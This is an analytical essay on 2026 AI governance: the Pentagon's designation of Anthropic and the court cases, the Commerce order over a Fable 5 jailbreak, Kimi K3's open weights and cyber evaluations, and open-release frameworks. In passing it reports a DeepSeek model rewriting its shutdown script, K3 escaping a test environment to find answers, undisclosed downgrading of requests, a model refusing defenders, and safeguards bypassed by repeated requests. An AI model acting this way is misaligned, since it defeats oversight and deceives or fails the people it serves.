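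In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Together, these threats treated Anthropic as too dangerous to buy from and its product as essential.

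Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Congress wrote the older law, Section 3252, after becoming concerned in 2010 that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the newer law, Section 4713, comes from a 2018 act and defines risk more broadly. Anthropic had to challenge the designations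 under the two laws in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who poses the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| **Court** | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
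| **Was the designation lawful?** | No (27 August) | Yes, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| **Was it retaliation for speech?** | Yes | No |

The Pentagon's case under Section 3252 rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. He also complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and said its leaders had questioned how the military was using Claude. The Pentagon's regulations required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, not Michael. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say the two sides were very close to a deal.

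### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The company had given undisputed evidence that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before approving it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many other suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon controls when it installs a new version.

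Lin found that the Pentagon's remaining claim, that it could no longer trust Anthropic, rested mainly on the company's public criticism. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech, and had punished Anthropic without first giving it a fair chance to respond. She also held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Hegseth had told Congress that no less intrusive measure would work, but had not named any he had considered. The government conceded that no law allowed him to ban military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

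Lin ruled against Anthropic on one main point, finding that the company had not shown that the president lacked the constitutional power to tell agencies to stop using its products. She still treated his order as part of the unlawful retaliation.

The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's restrictions, end its contracts with the company by lawful means, and choose another supplier. It therefore protects Anthropic much more than it protects the people the restrictions were meant to help, since the Pentagon can seek the same uses from another developer. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. In a leaked memo, Amodei reportedly called that deal's safety provisions "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival.

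### The appeals court's ruling

The Section 4713 case went to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court for the District of Columbia, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

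The court upheld the designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the legal sense, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it. Otherwise, she argued, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike.

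Her worry seems justified. The National Law Review points out that a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay could now count as a supply-chain risk. By the same logic, almost every commercial AI model would qualify, because its developer trained it to refuse some requests. The Pentagon could then pick which developers to designate.

Both courts can be right about the definitions, since the laws differ, but their disagreement about retaliation is harder to reconcile. Lin relied on the memo, which cites Anthropic's public statements as a reason the risk had grown. The D.C. Circuit relied on the fact that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and acted only once the company refused the contract terms. Hegseth first threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic refused those terms, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But a dispute over terms does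 not explain why he tried to stop other companies from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). It had appealed against a temporary injunction that Lin issued in March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

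Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He described much broader limits than the two restrictions in Lin's account of the negotiations.

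### Mythos, Fable and the order of 12 June

While the first dispute was in court, the government was also seeking Anthropic's help. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic briefed senior officials and gave some government partners access. Journalists soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos Preview. Lin treated this as evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

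In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

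The order applied only to foreigners, but an online service usually knows a user's location, not their nationality. A company with hundreds of millions of users could not sort them by nationality in an evening. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers to consider whether they now need ways to check nationality. Such checks would make it hard for anyone to use a leading closed model anonymously.

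The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product and is binding at once. Export controls usually work through published rules that specify which products need a licence and for which countries. In August 2022 the department used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips to China, about six weeks before it published general rules. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an export order could apply to foreigners working in Anthropic's own offices.

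A company has fewer ways to fight such a letter than Anthropic had against the Pentagon. Lin set the designation aside partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from that kind of review, though a company can still challenge them as unconstitutional.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It said they had described only a narrow one, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In a demonstration the company reviewed, this method found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Before the launch, testers including the American government and Britain's AI Security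 Institute had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to downplay the problem, and outsiders could not check its account without knowing the government's reasons. The example also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since anyone who asks it to repair a program also learns the program's weaknesses.

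The department granted a partial exemption on 26 June and lifted the order, with conditions, on 30 June, after 18 days. The government also approved customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which makes it harder to explain the June order as just a continuation of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Officials were deciding case by case who could use the leading models, before Congress had settled whether the government should have a general power to block them.

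### The case against the government

Critics of the government see a state using security powers without published rules. In February, Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before the Pentagon had written its risk assessment. Lin found that eight civilian agencies had unlawfully ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products because of the president's post, most within hours. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw a product from sale without knowing exactly what was wrong with it, so its competitors could not learn from the order how to avoid a similar one.

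Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that this order met none of those conditions. It argued that if any narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, nobody could release a new frontier model, because no developer can yet prevent all such jailbreaks.

In narrow corridor terms, the first dispute shows a strong state meeting some resistance. Anthropic sued on 9 March and got its injunction 17 days later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. But Anthropic could afford years of litigation, whereas a small supplier that depended on military contracts might have given in before the deadline. Trade associations told Lin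 that their members feared similar treatment.

The Commerce Department lifted the June order itself, so that episode is weaker evidence about whether anyone could have forced it to. A developer also has a reason not to sue the department over an earlier model if it needs the department's goodwill for its next one.

### The case against Anthropic

The government's supporters object to a private company setting terms for an elected government. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and Congress has not banned all the uses that Anthropic refused to support. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies.

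The most worrying evidence for this view is Michael's testimony that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of their limits. A commander under attack would have little time to wait for an answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, a company that can grant exceptions by phone has more discretion than one that applies a fixed rule, and the public would find it hard to scrutinise its decisions in a crisis.

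Anthropic's restrictions covered only its own product. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said there were many to choose from. If every leading developer had refused the same uses, together they would have come close to vetoing policy, but rivals were willing to allow those uses, so Anthropic mainly lost a customer.

The Pentagon dispute weakens Davidson and colleagues' hope that a supplier's terms of service might restrain a leader who wanted to abuse AI. They also favoured having several independent developers. Competition did limit Anthropic's power over the government, but it also let the government avoid Anthropic's restrictions by turning to other suppliers. Only a law would bind both the Pentagon and all of its suppliers.

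The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Lin accepts that the government may take its business elsewhere. By those principles, Anthropic was entitled to refuse and the Pentagon to leave, but Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from every military contractor is very hard to defend.

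### Anthropic's own control over access

Anthropic also exercises authority over people with much less power than the Pentagon. When it restricted Mythos Preview in April, it chose which organisations would get a head start in repairing their software. No law set the criteria, the people exposed to attack had no vote on who would be protected first, and a hospital or small country that Anthropic left out had no right of appeal. The restriction may still have been wise.

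Another problem was that Fable 5 downgraded some requests and Anthropic did not at first disclose this. Customers who are openly refused know to look elsewhere, but someone who unknowingly gets a weaker answer might conclude that a program has no serious flaws when the full model would have found one. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users thought its safeguards too broad, but users could not have complained about restrictions they did not know about.

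Monitoring also puts users' privacy at risk. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of Fable customers' data so that it could investigate jailbreaks. The data help the company catch abuse, but they also show what people have asked, and a government could try to obtain them.

People outside the United States depend on both Anthropic and the American government. The order of 12 June made no exception for allies, so its terms covered British citizens as well as Chinese ones, even though a British government institute had helped to test the model. A government or company that had built a service on Fable 5 lost access to the model in one evening and could do nothing about it.

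An open-weight model would have kept working, and this is the best argument for open release that either dispute provides. But the developer could not have shut such a model off within hours, and that ability would have been extremely valuable if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as the order implied.

### How customers reacted

The Pentagon's action alarmed customers outside the military. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with the company. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

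The September ruling may extend this effect. Contractors have been asked to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products, but the rule applies only to work done "as part of the performance" of a contract. It is unclear whether that includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude. The National Law Review expects that some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe, so an official can drive away more business than he can legally prohibit.

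The financial damage is harder to judge. Anthropic told Lin that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but her injunction kept most of them from taking full effect. When the company listed its shares on 19 November, investors valued it at almost $2 trillion. Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon because it had so many other customers, but a company that sold mainly to the government might not.

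Some people expected the June order to push customers towards open models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, the share held by the big closed labs fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, but most of that fall happened before the order came on 12 June. Lower prices and better open models, including those from China, are more likely reasons for the earlier decline. OpenRouter's customers can also change models easily, so they are a poor guide to what a bank or a ministry with a long contract would do. The order gave such customers a good reason to keep a downloaded model as a backup, but the OpenRouter figures don't show how many did.

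## Kimi K3 and the open-weights dispute of July 2026

Customers who wanted a downloaded model as a backup soon had a much better option. On 16 July 2026, less than five weeks after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Before Moonshot published them, some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and 25 companies and industry groups had signed a letter defending open weights.

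### What Moonshot released

Moonshot, which has only about 300 employees, soon ran short of computing power. Three days after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not keep up with demand (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own machines, so Moonshot could gain users it did not have the capacity to serve itself.

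Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. They take up 1.56 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer to run (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). The company also released some of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents on a large scale (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026).

K3 matched the best closed models at some tasks and fell far short at others. In a ranking based on which model's web pages people preferred, K3 scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. If these scores work like chess ratings, people preferred K3's pages to those of Fable 5, Anthropic's model, about 57% of the time. But K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90%.

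K3 gave Washington reason for concern because it made America's AI lead look smaller and raised doubts about the export controls on chips. American officials and AI companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

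American developers also often accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought K3's results were too good for distillation alone to explain. A ban on American use might have punished Moonshot for either practice, but people elsewhere could still have downloaded the weights.

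### How far open models trail closed ones

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already measuring the gap before K3. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen. CAISI (2026) estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task, then uses the difference between the two to calculate the model's chance of success.

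V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task more than tenfold, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

In July CAISI (2026) published similar results for GLM-5.2, a model from Z.AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models' hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

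| Open-weight model | Who measured it | Closed model of similar ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026)** | DeepSeek | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, overall | About 2 months |
| | CAISI | GPT-5, overall | About 8 months |
| | AISI | Opus 4.5, on short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| **GLM-5.2 (June 2026)** | CAISI | GPT-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| | CAISI | Opus 4.6, on hacking | About 4 months |
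| | AISI | Opus 4.5, on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |

DeepSeek's own figure for V4 Pro is so much smaller mainly because of the tests DeepSeek chose. On well-known science and mathematics tests, V4 Pro was within a few points of GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of translating programs from one language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead, but it committed to its tests before it had the results.

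CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, then tested K3 together before the weights came out. They published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which is the most serious result an attacker can achieve, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

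In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real networks would often be harder to attack.

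These figures probably overstate how much protection the gap provides. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but did not need to do so for K3 because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. If a closed model refuses to help a criminal, a weaker model that complies may be more useful to them.

The British institute found that open models trailed by four to seven months at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It sees this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Neither institute estimated K3's lag in months. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz (TheZvi) estimated that K3 was at least four months behind overall and probably six. He added that each month of lag now matters more because models improve faster.

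The gap has probably narrowed since. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot reported that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On one index, K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model, but on another it was 11 or 12 points behind the best ones, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). EconoTimes also reported in November that American limits on advanced computing could delay the next Chinese models, which would widen the gap again.

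### The letter and Amodei's reply

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter in defence of open weights, appeared on 24 July. Its signatories include Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, which hosts most of the well-known open models. On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by Dario Amodei, whom some had accused of wanting a ban to protect his business. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one.

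| Issue | The letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | Open weights create rivalry in models, chips, cloud services and applications | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| **Single points of failure** | If everyone relies on a few closed models, one breach or fault can affect them all | Gives no direct answer |
| **Making safeguards** | Many outsiders can find a model's flaws and develop protections | Openness may make this harder |
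| **Help to defenders** | Defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use | Attackers may gain more, especially in biology |
| **Irreversibility** | Developers lose control of the weights, but this does not justify a ban | Agrees, and wants tests before release |

Both sides stood to gain from their recommendations. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Dell sells servers, and Meta and Mistral publish their own models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups, many of which would benefit from cheap models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it may lose customers as free ones improve.

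A ban on Chinese models would have helped Anthropic, so Amodei argued against his company's interest when he opposed it. But his other proposals would also slow Chinese competitors. The tests he wants might be harder for open models to pass, because testers would have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards.

Moonshot also had commercial reasons for the release. Alibaba and Tencent back the company, and it was reportedly seeking $2 billion from investors before a possible listing in Hong Kong, according to Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3*.

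### What the evidence says about each claim

The evidence for more competition is good, though K3 itself was not especially cheap. It cost $0.94 per task in one comparison, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Other open models undercut the closed ones by far more, which saves money for attackers as well as legitimate users. The British institute estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

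Anthropic's customers had just experienced a single point of failure when the June order led the company to switch off its two strongest models in one evening. A popular open model can become one too. Tse and colleagues point out that if many companies build on the same weights, they all inherit the same flaws. Openness helps avoid this problem only if people use a variety of models.

The evidence on safeguards mostly supports Amodei. Safeguards on released models do not last, and some are easy to bypass without removing them. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused the British institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

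The safeguards a provider adds to its online service do not come with the model's weights. In a test by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried 40% of the time to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. With the provider's filters on, the rate fell to 12%, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download the model can add their own filters, but nobody can make them.

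As the letter says, openness helps people study safeguards. Some of the British institute's own safety research requires access to a model's weights. So open models can help researchers invent better protections, though developers may find these easiest to enforce on closed models.

The best example of open models helping defenders is Hugging Face's response to an attack by OpenAI's models during a test. A closed model refused to help Hugging Face's staff respond, so they turned to an open Chinese one. The company fended off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The refusal fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that models often cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

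This is only one case, and Hugging Face signed the letter, but the problem is general. Developers of closed models could reduce it by approving trusted defenders in advance, but they would then be deciding who counts as a defender, and a small hospital might not get approval before it needed help. On the other side of the dispute, the FBI found that attackers who used ARTEX most often connected it to Chinese models.

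Amodei doubts that defenders would have the advantage mainly because, as Hendrycks and colleagues also argue, an attacker could make a pathogen much faster than anyone could protect people from it. His example is the American crash programme for Covid vaccines.

The tests of K3 covered only hacking, so they don't show what it can do in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. Amodei writes that rigorous tests before release should settle such matters, rather than assumptions.

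The two sides therefore disagree less about bans than about what should happen before a release. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warns against premature restrictions. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would exempt weaker models, such as those from universities.

Amodei has the stronger argument on this point, because a government that waits for a released model to cause harm cannot then withdraw it. However, mandatory tests give power to whoever decides what counts as a pass. The Commerce Department had shown in June that officials could stop access to a model without publishing the standard it had failed.

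### Amodei's two nightmare scenarios

In the reply, Amodei restates two "nightmare scenarios" from *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay from six months earlier. In the first, which worries him more, an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people far more deeply than before. He regards the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable threat, though not the only one.

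Amodei says it does not matter in this scenario whether the model's weights are public. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security.

In the second scenario, people misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or the models have serious alignment problems. Amodei thinks open weights may add to these dangers, whichever country they come from.

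In the first scenario, a despotic Leviathan has better tools. The second is mostly about what anyone might do with a capable model, and is close to Bostrom's Type 1 vulnerability. The danger in the second is greatest where a government cannot catch people who misuse the model.

A ban on American companies using Chinese models would not stop the Chinese government from building a model for its army. It also would not help prevent misuse of K3, because the people most likely to misuse it are not legitimate American businesses.

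Amodei proposes different remedies for the two dangers. For the first, he wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the frontier with fewer chips. The letter accepts targeted legal measures against unlawful copying but defends distillation as a normal technique, so they disagree mainly about which cases are unlawful.

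His remedy for the second danger is mandatory testing. He says it would have to be global to work, but American testing exempts Chinese open models. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, because they would endanger China too.

K3 provides mixed evidence on chip controls. Moonshot had to turn away subscribers because it lacked computing power, which suggests that chips still matter. But it also built a model close to the frontier, and Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad.

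Controls may also have encouraged open releases. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks Chinese companies publish weights partly because they lack the computing power to serve customers themselves. If he is right, measures aimed at Amodei's first scenario may have made the second more likely. Amodei expects the opposite, because a shortage of chips also makes it harder to train dangerous models that American law cannot reach. Both effects could be real, in which case controls would lead China to produce weaker models but publish more of them.

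His first scenario, in which a foreign dictatorship has the best AI, also leaves out much of what worries the letter's signatories, who describe a few American companies that everyone else has to depend on. Keeping chips from China does not reduce that dependence and might increase it if Chinese open models fell behind.

### China's own discussion of limits

Ball was surprised that the Chinese government allowed the release of such a capable model, and thought the main reason was that officials do not see AI as an existential threat. Some Chinese institutions have nevertheless begun to discuss limits. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. This guidance covers how to release models and does not prohibit their release.

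Companies have gone further, as Moonshot did when it left hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's training data. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. The released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained with the hacking material included solved 90.5%. Leaving the material out therefore removed only a small part of the improvement, and the model released to the public was still far better at hacking than K3, which had alarmed Washington in July.

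DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December that sets conditions for future releases, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will approve a model's online service and the release of its weights separately. It also has three risk levels, which 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes:

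- **L1.** The model poses less risk than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek can publish the weights.
- **L2.** The risk equals or exceeds that of the strongest open model but stays below that of the leading frontier models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the model meets extra conditions.
- **L3.** This is the highest level. DeepSeek must record that the model is a safe distance from certain red lines, or it will not publish the weights.

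The first level is a test of marginal risk, so DeepSeek's threshold rises each time any company publishes a stronger model, even carelessly. K3's release alone could have moved some later models from L2 to L1.

An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees the policy, but its members come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Under the arrangement DeepSeek describes, the company that wants to release the model also makes the final decision.

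### Replacing the yes-or-no question

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, had already proposed a tiered approach in *Beyond the Binary*. Developers would be allowed to release a model more or less openly depending on the evidence about that model. They object that one company can publish a model with hardly any testing even though another would consider the same model too dangerous to release.

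They also think "open-weight model" is too broad a category for a single rule. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in 2025, the largest were about 400 times the size of the smallest. A strict rule for all ten would burden small, harmless models, while a relaxed one would miss the few that could do harm.

They divide the work among three groups. Developers and their funders would build and release the models, safety institutes and other experts would set thresholds and test models against them, and governments would enforce the standards and prepare the public. A weak state could rely on a foreign institute's tests, but it would still have to enforce the standards and prepare the public itself.

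Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can control its risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense because nobody can reverse the decision. But as long as users can remove nearly every safeguard, developers may be unable to provide that evidence for any model with dangerous abilities. The most capable models would then stay closed, and people who worry about concentrated power would have the same objection as before.

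The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues goes into more detail about how a developer should decide. It has six stages and covers only open models close to the frontier. Moonshot released K3 before the framework existed, but the public evidence is good enough to see roughly what the framework would have recommended:

1. **Identify the risks.** The main risk for which there is evidence is hacking. Tse and colleagues also include accidents, such as a company weakening K3's refusals while adapting it for ordinary work. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Concordia AI's shutdown test is a reason to reconsider, since the DeepSeek model behaved worse without its provider's filters. K3 itself drew scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment and looked up the answers online.

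2. **Set thresholds.** A developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how much harm society can absorb. K3 is so large that only skilled teams can modify it, but one such team could remove its refusals and offer the result to everyone else. It is harder to judge how much harm society can absorb, because the weights reach every country at once. A threshold based on China's defences would be too high for a country with defences like those of Costa Rica in 2022.

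3. **Analyse the model.** K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so it added something to what people could already download, though it trailed the best closed models. Tse and colleagues also want developers to retrain a model as an attacker would and test the result. K3.1 Pro shows why this matters, because it is K3 with much more training added, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The extra training raised its exploit score from 33.3% to 81%. Few attackers have Moonshot's resources, but the July tests clearly did not measure the most that K3's weights could do.

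4. **Evaluate the risk.** Tse and colleagues put models in a green zone (publish), a yellow zone (publish in stages or to selected users) or a red zone (suspend the release). K3 fits best in yellow. Its failure to achieve the most serious kind of exploit counts against red, as does the fact that stronger models were already on sale. But green requires the risk to be acceptable even after malicious retraining, which is doubtful for a model that had already completed a simulated attack on a company.

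5. **Reduce the risk.** In the yellow zone, a developer could follow the example of Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested that model first, other users then got access through an online service, and Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Moonshot waited 11 days between launching K3 and publishing its weights, but it had offered the service to the public from the start, so defenders got no head start. Moonshot could also have filtered K3's training data, as it later did for K3.1 Pro, though a user can still give a filtered model the missing information.

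6. **Govern the release.** Moonshot published a technical report with the weights, which helps outsiders to check the model. Hosting companies could ask customers who they are and watch for abuse. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies a released model to cause harm.

The framework would therefore probably have delayed K3's full release rather than prevented it. A delay would have helped organisations that had enough skilled staff to find and repair their own flaws using an early version. It would have done less for a government without such staff, unless someone else did the repairs.

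The framework is voluntary, and a developer that follows it may lose users to one that does not. By midday on the day after K3's launch, shares in Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, had fallen 21.9% in Hong Kong. Z.AI still held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August while it finished testing, but it may find that harder to justify to investors if competitors keep publishing theirs within days.

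## Who answers for released weights: California, the European Union and Congress

The framework by Tse and colleagues binds only developers that choose to follow it. A law can bind every developer within a government's reach, but developers cannot control copies of weights they have published. Lawmakers therefore have to decide what responsibility a developer has for a model it cannot withdraw, who may block a release, and what limits that power.

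### SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) describes the cost threshold and the bill's late revisions.

Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The first version of the bill defined this as stopping every copy and modified version of the model, apparently including those on other people's computers. Nobody can do that once the weights are public, so the requirement would have amounted to a ban on open release above the threshold. Wiener then narrowed the requirement to copies that the developer controls.

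Developers still had the more demanding duty of taking reasonable care that neither the model nor modified versions of it would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from attacks on infrastructure. The original developer stayed responsible for a modified version unless somebody else spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it.

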